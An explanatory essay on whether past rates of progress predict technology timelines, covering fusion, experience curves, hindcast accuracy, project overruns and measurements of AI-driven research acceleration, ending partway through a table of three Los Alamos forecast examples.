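# Is the past a reliable guide to technology timelines? How computing, AI and new ways of organising work affect development schedules

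## What does it mean to forecast a technology from its past?

Technological forecasting means estimating when a technology will work, what it will cost and how soon people will use it widely. Most forecasters start from the historical pace, which is the rate at which a technology or a group of similar ones has advanced per calendar year, and expect it to continue. Others argue that software, artificial intelligence (AI) and new ways of working now shorten development so much that this pace is out of date, even for hard physical technologies such as chips, medicines, fusion reactors and molecular manufacturing (the proposed use of programmable molecular machines to build products with atomic precision).

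Nuclear fusion, the merging of light atomic nuclei to release energy, is the standard example of a technology that has taken longer than forecast. In February 1968 the fusion researcher David J. Rose predicted that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might enter the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, which reprints the original item. On that schedule the first plants would have been running by about 2003. *Fusion power's future*, by the physicist Peter Turchi (2022), describes how the predicted wait grew over sixty years. When the research programmes were 10 years old the reactor was 10 years away, when they were 20 years old it was 20 years away, and so on. This record doesn't prove that fusion is still decades off. Turchi also points out that people once told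 the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. A long wait is evidence of something, but it is hard to say what it shows and how strongly.

### Three uses of the past

Extrapolation means extending a past trend to predict a future value or date. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, at a rate that differs between technologies. In their model, the logarithm of cost falls by the same average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. These shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. Extrapolation also requires past measurements, and fusion power has no price trend to extend because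 nobody has sold electricity from a fusion plant. A forecaster could use a trend in a laboratory quantity, such as plasma temperature, to predict when a plant will work, but only if they already know what value it needs and that nothing else is missing.

When there is no trend to extend, forecasters may still be able to use precedents. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can help predict it. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) explains how to use one. The forecaster picks a class broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out the spread of its outcomes, and places the new project within that spread, without trying to imagine what will go wrong. Flyvbjerg retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story of his team, which was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that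 they needed another 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared, and the expert recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish.

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, built a class of this sort for technologies. They measured the time from first laboratory prototype to widespread use for 13 products, from the car to LED lights. The median was 32 years. The LCD television was fastest at 20 years and the car slowest at 69. The four ways of generating electricity had a median of 43 years and the nine consumer and end-use products a median of 27, so the choice of class alone can move a forecast by 16 years. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failures, so their figures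 show how long successful technologies took but not how likely a technology is to succeed. Flyvbjerg concedes that a good class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, which are the ones at issue here.

Some technologies have neither a trend nor close precedents, only a long run of failed attempts. A forecaster can still infer difficulty from the length of the run. The traditional tool is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. It needs separate trials, and time does not come in trials. After one empty decade the rule gives a two-thirds chance of another if the forecaster counts in decades, but 11 in 21 if the forecaster counts in years. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, remove this quirk. If people have tried for T years without success, then the chance of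 no success in the next t years is

1 / (1 + t/T)

When t equals T, this equals one half. After sixty years of failure, the rule gives even odds of waiting at least sixty more and a 14% chance of success within ten. Turchi's joke therefore matches the median forecast of a respectable statistical rule, which is always that the remaining wait for the reactor will be as long as the wait so far.

The rule assumes that the forecaster began with almost no idea how hard the task was. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it does badly where there was good reason to expect a long wait. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* gives an example using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Laplace's original rule, counted in years, implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91%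 in the first ten, which nobody should have believed in 1956. Davidson looked at other ambitious research goals and set the first year's chance at about 1 in 300. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is then 1 in (300 + n), so the 64 failures up to 2020 lower it only to 1 in 364. A record of being "decades away for decades" should therefore greatly change the forecast of someone who began with no opinion, but barely change that of someone who always expected slow progress.

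### Which date?

People can agree about the history and still disagree about timelines because they are dating different events. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) separates four processes that forecasters often treat as one.

| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New research idea to solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks: first models of neurons in 1943, and some sixty years of research on the way to today's language models |
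| Hype | No set length, but very fast | AI agents: on no San Francisco buses in mid-2025, in nearly all AI advertising on them by August 2026 |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux: begun in 1991 as a free version of the 1969 system Unix; Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale | Domestic electrification, container shipping |

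Once a technique works in the laboratory, Brooks adds, there is often a gold rush in which a major improvement arrives every six months or so. Anyone who assumes the whole process moves at that pace will expect mass use within a few years. Self-driving cars have taken much longer. Brooks attended a talk in 1987 that showed one on a freeway outside Munich, and he rode in another in 2012. In August 2026 he found that Waymo, the market leader, was licensed for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the technology arrived almost forty years ago or has barely arrived now, depending on whether they count a demonstration or mass use as its arrival.

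The scholarly literature has the same problem. Definitions of "widespread" use range from 1% to 50% of the potential market, and Gross and colleagues attribute part of the dispute over whether energy transitions are fast or slow to this variation. Their own threshold is 20% of a technology's peak. The starting date is just as hard to fix. Scientists established the photovoltaic effect in the late 1870s, but Bell Laboratories made its silicon solar cell in 1954, so the age of solar power varies by three quarters of a century depending on which event is treated as the start.

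The stages also respond to different pressures. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, tracks more than 600 energy technologies. Its *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) reports that about 40% of the designs and components not yet on the market have moved up a step in maturity since 2020. Among technologies already on sale in 2020, only 20% have progressed further. Once a technology is on sale, the obstacles are mostly buyers, prices and regulation, and better laboratories do little to remove them.

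Brooks chose his examples from memory rather than sampling them, so his durations are rules of thumb, though they are consistent with the 32-year median from Gross and colleagues. A reader of the essay asked whether the cycles are now getting shorter, perhaps 10 years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks answered that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in every one of the earlier cases. The 13 products offer slight support for the reader's suggestion, since the recent ones did spread faster. But Gross and colleagues caution that the sample is small and that their measure makes new products look faster, because a technology that is still growing reaches 20% of today's number sooner than 20% of its eventual peak.

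### Calendar time and research effort

All these methods measure time in years, but a technology's progress depends on research effort (the amount of work that people or machines put in), the tools they have and the earlier inventions they can build on. Years are a fair proxy for research effort when the effort per year is steady, but it often varies.

In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Carlos Paz-Soldan attributes fusion's long delay largely to money. Funding surged after the energy crisis of the 1970s, budgets collapsed when oil prices fell in the late 1980s, and the programme stagnated for twenty years. This explanation is convenient for Paz-Soldan, who directs a fusion research centre and wants more funding. But to the extent that his history is accurate, the stagnant years are poor evidence that fusion is hard, because little work was done in them.

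The computing power researchers use can also stall. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, observed that the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Computers grew cheaper, but funding fell and researchers spread it over more and smaller machines. After 1990 the power doubled every year. If AI lacked computing power, then thirty years of disappointing results were about as informative as one year of them. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether the argument was really that progress depends on the median researcher's computer. This is a fair challenge to anyone who measures progress by an input instead of by years, because there are usually several inputs to choose from and the choice changes the forecast.

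Davidson measured how much a forecast changes with the unit used to count past research. In 2020, the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researcher-years and 15% counting computing power, though the last figure also gives half its weight to a later start for serious research. These numbers are no use as forecasts now, and they left out all evidence of how capable AI systems already were, but they do isolate the effect of the choice of unit. Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year, and at that rate the total of all researcher-years ever worked doubles in about seven years. If effort replaces time in Sevilla and Erdil's rule, the wait for even odds of success after 64 years of failure therefore shrinks from 64 years to about seven. I would not trust either figure very far, but they differ only because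 one counts years and the other counts effort.

A sharper example comes from mathematics in 2026. Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and found that the unsolved share halves about every 117 years, or a 0.6% chance of resolution per year. The list may be biased because people remember some conjectures better than others. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, was about 166 years old at the start of 2026, and the rule from Sevilla and Erdil also gives 0.6% for a problem of that age. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved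 math’s most famous problem*.

One unlikely event does not refute a base rate, but Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved with AI since September. At 0.6% a year, that many solutions in three months would require a pool of more than a hundred thousand comparable problems. The old rate reasonably summarised what human mathematicians achieved per year, and it stopped applying when the tools changed.

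### What faster tools do to a schedule

Mathematics is also unusual because its results can be checked without physical work. Alpöge released the proof on a Friday as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and by Saturday independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checkers and confirmed it. Most physical technologies involve steps such as pouring concrete or waiting for a patient to recover, which limit how much a faster tool can speed up the whole project.

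The arithmetic is simple. Compressible time is the part of a schedule that better tools or more workers can shorten. Incompressible time is the part that biology, physics, construction or required waiting fixes. The speed-up factor of a step or a project is its old duration divided by its new one. If every compressible step speeds up by the same factor, then

new duration = compressible time / speed-up factor + incompressible time

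Suppose a project used to take ten years, two of which cannot be shortened. If everything else becomes ten times faster, the other eight years shrink to 0.8 and the project takes 2.8 years, an overall speed-up of about 3.6. Tools a hundred times faster would reduce the total to 2.08 years, a speed-up of 4.8. However fast the tools become, the speed-up cannot exceed 5 while those two years remain.

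This calculation resembles Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, which describes the limit on the gain from adding processors to a machine. If a fraction p of a program's running time can be spread over more processors, and that part then runs s times faster, the whole program runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. With p at 0.8 and s at 10, the answer is again 3.6. The law is harder to apply to a project, because a forecaster has to estimate the parts that nobody has finished, whereas a programmer can time the parts of a program. The formula also assumes that steps follow one another, but managers can sometimes overlap them.

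The same calculation shows why the choice of end date matters so much. In the data from Gross and colleagues, the car took 23 years to get from invention to market and another 46 to reach widespread use. If engineers had developed it ten times faster but buyers had taken just as long to adopt it, the total would have fallen from 69 years to about 48, a speed-up of 1.4 times. Adoption can be much faster than that. Combined-cycle gas turbines, an efficient kind of gas-fired power plant, reached widespread use in Britain within five years of the end of a 15-year moratorium on gas generation. A change of policy ended the moratorium, which better design software would not have shortened, so a forecaster has to ask which parts of a schedule a particular tool cannot shorten.

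## How accurate have forecasts based on past trends been?

Researchers can test trend forecasting without waiting decades for the result. In a method called hindcasting, they forecast a technology's prices using only the records up to a chosen past year, then compare the forecast with what happened. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the complete record, because a formula can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

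### Does progress follow time or production?

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas for forecasting costs, using yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies. The data covered between 10 and 39 years for each technology. In the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft, unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. This pattern is also called an experience curve.

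Nagy and colleagues took each possible year in each record as a starting point, fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast the later years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by Moore's law. A formula based only on annual production made worse short-range forecasts. Another, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, aluminium and refined cane sugar were among the easiest to forecast.

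The near-tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal gave in 1979. Suppose that cost falls exponentially at a rate a and cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g. Then

cost is proportional to (cumulative production)^(−a/g)

which is Wright's law. Solar panels show how well this works. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, measured a continuous rate of 12.1% a year for the fall in panel costs and 31.8% a year for the growth in cumulative production. The ratio is 0.38, and when they estimated the exponent in Wright's law directly they also got 0.38. That exponent means a 23% fall in cost per doubling, and production doubled about every 2.2 years. For solar panels, "11% cheaper every year" and "23% cheaper every doubling" were two descriptions of the same history.

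Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which real forecasters don't have. Across 51 technologies, it still beat Moore's law only slightly, because cumulative production grew so smoothly that knowing it added little to knowing the date.

The two laws give different forecasts when production speeds up or slows down. If solar production began to grow faster, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate under Moore's. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to decide between the laws, and wartime production provides a better test. Lower costs may also cause production to rise, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

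Neither law has a term for research effort or for the quality of engineers' tools. If better design software cut costs without raising output, costs would fall faster than either law predicts, for a reason neither law includes. So the hindcasts can show that past trends usually persisted, but not that they would persist if the way people do research changed greatly.

### How wide is the error band?

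A price forecast for ten years ahead is not much use without a range. Farmer and Lafond derived one from their model of accumulating shocks, which statisticians call a random walk with drift. Let s be the yearly noise (the standard deviation of the yearly change in the logarithm of cost), m the number of years of past data and T the number of years ahead. Then

variance of the forecast error = s² × (T + T²/m)

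The first term, T, comes from future shocks, one for each year. The second, T²/m, comes from the slight error in estimating the average yearly fall from m years of noisy data, which compounds every year. The second term is larger when the forecaster has little data or is forecasting far ahead.

Take T = 10 and m = 20. The bracket is 10 + 100/20 = 15, and its square root is about 3.9, so the typical error after ten years is 3.9 times the typical yearly shock. For solar panels up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond put the average fall at about 10% a year and s at 0.15. The typical error is then 0.58 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 1.8. In words:

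- The central forecast is that panels will cost 37% of today's price in ten years.
- There is about a two-in-three chance that the real price will be within a factor of 1.8 of that, or between 21% and 66% of today's price.
- For 95% confidence the range is 12% to 118%, which includes a small chance that panels become no cheaper at all.

The uncertainty looks greater when the band is converted to dates. Panels would take about six years to reach the price expected in year ten with the good luck that gives the 21% figure, and about 19 years with equally bad luck. The range is this wide even with a fairly steady trend and 20 years of data, so a forecaster who names a single year is claiming far more than the method can support.

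Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only six years of prices. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implies. The main reason seems to be that years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to be followed by similar years, so shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. Their correction for this widens the two-in-three range in the solar example to about 17–80%. Beyond 11 years, progress was also a little slower than forecast, although fewer records were long enough to test this.

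Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors shrank as they used longer histories, up to the 16 years in their main comparison, about as much as they should if the underlying pace of progress were constant. If the pace had changed often, using only recent years would have worked better. Some of the records did contain structural breaks, meaning changes in the process behind a trend after which the old trend no longer predicts well, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts overall. I think this is the best statistical evidence for trusting the historical pace. However, many of the series are for industrial chemicals and come from a book published in 1972, so they cannot show whether recent AI has caused a break.

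### Do experts do better?

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) found that probability ranges produced from Moore's and Wright's laws contained the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies much more often than ranges experts had given in past surveys. The formulas used only earlier data, while experts may also know about a new factory or a failed prototype that has not yet affected prices. The formulas' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by one of the research centres involved.

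The experts' main fault was overconfidence. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that earlier reviews found the same problem, with real values falling outside experts' ranges too often. But the test covered only six technologies over at most ten years, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that formulas are always better than experts.

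Both the experts and the formulas also underestimated how fast costs would fall for five of the six technologies. For this hardware, the historical pace was too slow a guide. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by government policies and social and market forces. Because the six technologies shared these influences, they should count as fewer than six independent cases.

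Adding restrictions to a simple trend can also make forecasts less accurate. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams that build large models of the economy and the energy system.

| | Yearly fall in cost | Total fall over ten years |
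|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Upper limit of all projections | below 6% | below 46% |
| What happened | 15% | 80% |

The modelling teams call these figures projections because they do not intend them as forecasts, but governments use them to plan. Many of the models use Wright's law, with added limits on how fast a technology can spread and floors below which its cost cannot fall. Actual solar costs repeatedly fell below the assumed floors. Gambhir (2021) gives the case for some limit of this kind, because shortages of materials or a physical ceiling on efficiency could stop a technology from getting cheaper as it did before. Some such limit must apply eventually, but the solar record suggests that modellers are poor at guessing where it is. Way and colleagues use no floors, which seems reasonable for a decade or two but harder to defend for a century.

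### How have the forecasts fared since?

Nagy and colleagues also made a forecast, using data up to 2009. They expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. A smooth path between the two gives about 3.5 cents for 2025. They put the cost at large installations at two-thirds of the home figure, which makes 2.3 cents. The actual world average for 2025 was 4.4 cents, unchanged from 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs 2025*. This is nearly twice the central forecast but well inside the error range, a respectable result after sixteen years. Allowing for inflation since 2009 would narrow the gap.

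Dardour and Zamora (2026), writing for the same agency, see the costs of solar and onshore wind power starting to stabilise as the technologies mature, and expect them to fall more slowly up to 2035. It is too early to call this a structural break. If the cost of solar electricity varies around its trend about as much as the price of panels does, a year with no change instead of a 10% fall is a miss of about two-thirds of a typical yearly deviation. Several flat years in a row would be much stronger evidence of a break.

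McKerracher, of the research company BloombergNEF, reports that the average price of lithium-ion battery packs fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, which is about 16% a year. The fall in 2025 was only 8%, and BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes it partly to excess factory capacity and fierce competition. Both can lower prices without any technical progress, and their effect can reverse. The installed cost of complete battery storage plants fell faster, by nearly 30% in 2025, according to Dardour and Zamora. *Clean technology cost projections* cites recent research in which forecasters still generally seem too cautious about solar power and batteries.

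Way and colleagues forecast that electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, would become cheaper, but with a very wide range because the price record was short and volatile. The cost of installing them then rose by more than half, according to newmobility.news' *Blow for hydrogen growth* (2024), which describes a BloombergNEF survey and attributes the rise to the cost of materials, utilities and labour in Europe and the United States. The Danish Energy Agency also raised its cost estimates after finding its earlier assumptions too optimistic.

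Experience curves are hard to forecast with, partly because they require more choices than their simple formula suggests. An analyst has to decide whether factories in China and Germany share the same experience, and whether the electrolyser and the construction work around it follow one curve or several. *The structure of technological learning* shows that different defensible answers lead to materially different forecasts, even when the assumed learning rate is the same. These choices can determine the forecast for electrolysers, which have ten years of price data, but they matter less for solar, where forty years of prices rule out many of them.

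### How often do trends jump?

A random walk with modest yearly shocks would rarely produce a breakthrough that delivers decades of progress at once. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such breakthroughs in the history of 37 technological trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, so a 50-unit jump in a record that had been rising by one unit a year counted as a 50-year jump. The group found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, that clearly amounted to more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. It also found 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

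Those numbers are not a base rate. The group went looking for jumps and took suggestions from the public, so its sample contains many more of them than a random set of technologies would. Some of the jumps also reflected greater ambition rather than new technology. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) notes that many records for tall structures and large ships were set because somebody had the money and the desire to build one with existing methods.

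Korzekwa, who worked on the project, was often surprised by how much progress came just before a famous advance. In many cases, this progress drastically shrank the apparent jump or eliminated it. The laser of 1960 followed electrical discharge lamps in the 1930s and the argon flash, an explosively driven light source, in the early 1940s. Steamships cut the time needed to cross the Atlantic by three-quarters during the century that included the first Atlantic telegraph cable and the first Atlantic flight. A forecaster who looked at recent decades as well as the long-term average would have had some warning. Even nuclear weapons fit the pattern loosely. The energy in a given mass of explosive had risen by only 20% in the previous hundred years, but Korzekwa points to at least one notable advance in conventional explosives a few years before the first bomb.

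Changes in the pace of progress after an advance are a bigger problem for trend forecasts. The brightness of the best artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser appeared. Telecommunications performance doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards. In these cases the old trend gave the wrong slope as well as the wrong level, so the error grew every year. Computer hardware, by contrast, kept to a smooth trend through several changes of underlying technology. Korzekwa calls these patterns impressions, has not tested them statistically, and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

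Space launch falls somewhere between these cases. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that launch costs follow Wright's law very closely over the whole space age, but a statistical test shows a structural break around 2010, after which costs fell faster with each doubling of the mass sent to orbit. Someone forecasting in 2009 would have been right to use Wright's law but would have underestimated the later rate of decline. The paper forecasts a fall from about $3,800 per kilogram now to $300 in 2040 if the mass launched keeps growing at its recent rate.

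### What happens to individual projects?

Cost trends average over thousands or millions of copies of a product. The first fusion plant or the first factory for a new medicine is a single project, and forecasts for single projects have been much less accurate. Flyvbjerg compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Rail projects cost 45% more than planned on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more and roads 20% more. These overruns did not shrink over the 70 years the data covered, although engineers' and planners' tools improved greatly.

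Reference class forecasting uses this record to correct new estimates. Based on the rail data, a planner who wants even odds of staying within budget would need to add 40% to the initial estimate, and one who wants an 80% chance would need to add 57%. Flyvbjerg applied this method to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a base estimate of £255 million. The corrected figures were £357 million for even odds and £400 million for an 80% chance, compared with the £320 million the planners had allowed.

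His later collection covers more than 16,000 projects of many kinds, and only 8.5% of them met both their budget and their schedule. The average cost overrun was about 1% for solar plants, 13% for wind farms, 39% for railways and 120% for nuclear power stations. Builders of a solar plant install the same small unit thousands of times, so they have already made most of the possible mistakes, while builders of a nuclear station may never have built one before. In the trend data, solar panels likewise became cheaper for decades, while nuclear electricity became more expensive over the period Farmer and Lafond studied. They add that, for decades, experts' cost forecasts for American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

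Planners often reply that their own project is unlike the earlier ones. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues call the tendency to see one's project as more unusual than it is "uniqueness bias". They asked managers how unique their projects were and found that the projects rated more unique tended to perform worse. This correlation doesn't show that the belief causes poor performance, since truly new projects are probably harder. Either way, a planner who believes that a project has no precedent has a reason to expect a longer schedule, yet people usually cite that belief as a reason to ignore other projects' overruns.

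New tools could shorten projects even if overruns remain common. An overrun is measured against a project's own plan, so a project could take half as long as its predecessors and still be late. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate separately how much new tools shorten projects and how far projects overrun their plans before combining the two.

### Did only the successes leave records?

One objection is that the smooth cost curves come from technologies that succeeded. Compiling a price history takes years of sales, so products that never worked or never found buyers don't have one. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of both cost and production data. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. The 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, crude oil,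 maize and gas pipelines. Way and colleagues say that most technologies have not become cheaper after inflation. Carbon capture, for instance, has shown no fall in cost over its 50 years of commercial use.

The objection is right that the sample is limited, but this undermines the forecasts less than it might seem to. Cane sugar, for example, failed Farmer and Lafond's test for improvement, yet it was among the easiest technologies to forecast in the study by Nagy and colleagues, which had no such test. Trend forecasts can work without falling costs, because when a technology's price has been flat for thirty years they predict that it will stay flat, and that is usually correct. The hindcasts also measure only how well a trend continues once a technology has one, so failures that never reached the market don't affect the result.

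The evidence is much thinner for technologies that nobody has sold yet. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviewed the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* and found the forecasts poor. It suggested that the magazine probably put too much weight on new science, and that watching for rapid, sustained improvement might work better. If so, a cost trend is informative partly because many promising ideas never develop one.

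*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a promising method, from Sievert and colleagues (2024), for forecasting costs before a trend exists. They asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much each installation needed customising, rather than what it would cost, and then took learning rates from past technologies with similar ratings. When they checked the method against solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the real costs. All three technologies reached the market, so the method has not been tested on one that failed. It also needs a design concrete enough for experts to rate, which some proposed technologies lack.

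## Why might the past pace of a technology mislead?

People who reject extrapolation for today's technologies can accept every result from the hindcasts, because their objection is that the conditions behind past trends are ending.

1. The past pace of a technology depended on the tools and labour that people had for the work.
2. Both are now changing quickly, because software replaces physical trial and error and AI does a growing share of the research.
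3. A step that used to take a year therefore takes less than a year now.
4. So past durations overstate how long the same steps will take in future.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second needs to be stronger than it looks, because tools were also improving while the old trends were forming. Computer hardware kept to a smooth trend through decades in which chip designers replaced drawing boards with design software. A historical pace therefore already includes the effect of tools improving at an ordinary rate. The conclusion follows only if tools are improving faster than they did before, and in the steps that take up most of the time. Planners have long found reasons to exempt their own project from the record (the uniqueness bias described earlier), so the claim needs to be supported by measurements.

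### How fast are the tools changing?

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI models attempt them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) covered 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025 and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

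The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The original seven-month trend was too slow, since it would have predicted about seven hours. People who say that trends are out of date are also relying on this trend.

The measured rate depends on which tasks the testers choose. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used mostly the same models. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks meant to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Growth would still be fast after any plausible correction of this kind, but a forecast could easily change by a year.

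A bigger limitation is that computers can check the answers to most of these tasks. AI companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures have clearly accelerated since 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. But it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff to judge, and the staff found none of the designs useful. However, the newest models came out as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly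 below the bar" a year earlier.

Records of everyday work give shorter horizons than the benchmark. The AI company OpenAI tracks how often its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) complete its researchers' real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. At the October rate, agents succeed half the time on tasks of very roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

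In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The figure is about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, while estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist in the particular problem might be up to ten times faster. That could explain most of the gap at 50% success but not at 80%.

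A constant 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real work would put real work only about a year and a half behind, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings and each takes 3.6 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, and if that continues, the benchmark's growth rate is also too high for real work.

### From faster tasks to faster research

Longer tasks don't translate directly into faster progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the effect on a whole company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own index of model capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

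In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them as much as 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If both figures were right, they would be consistent, under Amdahl's law, with AI speeding up only about half of the original work.

The public cannot properly check the 1.9 figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and the years used as a baseline may have been unusually slow.

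Even so, a doubling would matter a lot to someone forecasting from past trends. AI research is also close to the best case for the argument, because researchers do nearly all of it on computers and build the tools themselves.

AI can make each attempt at a problem cheaper as well as faster. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) imagine six mathematicians looking for ways to factor large numbers, which would break some codes. Each is paid $20,000 a month, and together they produce one promising new idea a year, at a cost of $1.44 million. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each AI attempt costs 30 cents, so it would be worth making even if it were nearly five million times less likely to succeed than the team's idea.

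These figures are assumptions, and they depend on having a quick way to tell whether an attempt has worked. Anyone can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors together, but a candidate alloy for a reactor wall may need years of exposure to radiation before anyone knows whether it is good enough.

### Three forecasts from Los Alamos

Generous and his co-authors wrote their paper at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In the passage best known among forecasters, they imagine an analyst in about 2010 or 2015 who has to predict three scientific advances from the pace of progress at the time.

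| Advance | Past pace | Size of the advance | Forecast at the past pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the shapes of the most complex proteins | From 14% accuracy in 1994 to 32% in 2016, or 0.82 points a year | Close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement | 2070s |
| Simulating the weather | Computing speed doubles every 18 months | 45,000 times faster, or 15.5 doublings | 23 years after 2022, so 2045 |
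| Finding stable new inorganic materials | 2,500 a year | Nearly 400,000 | Almost 160 years |

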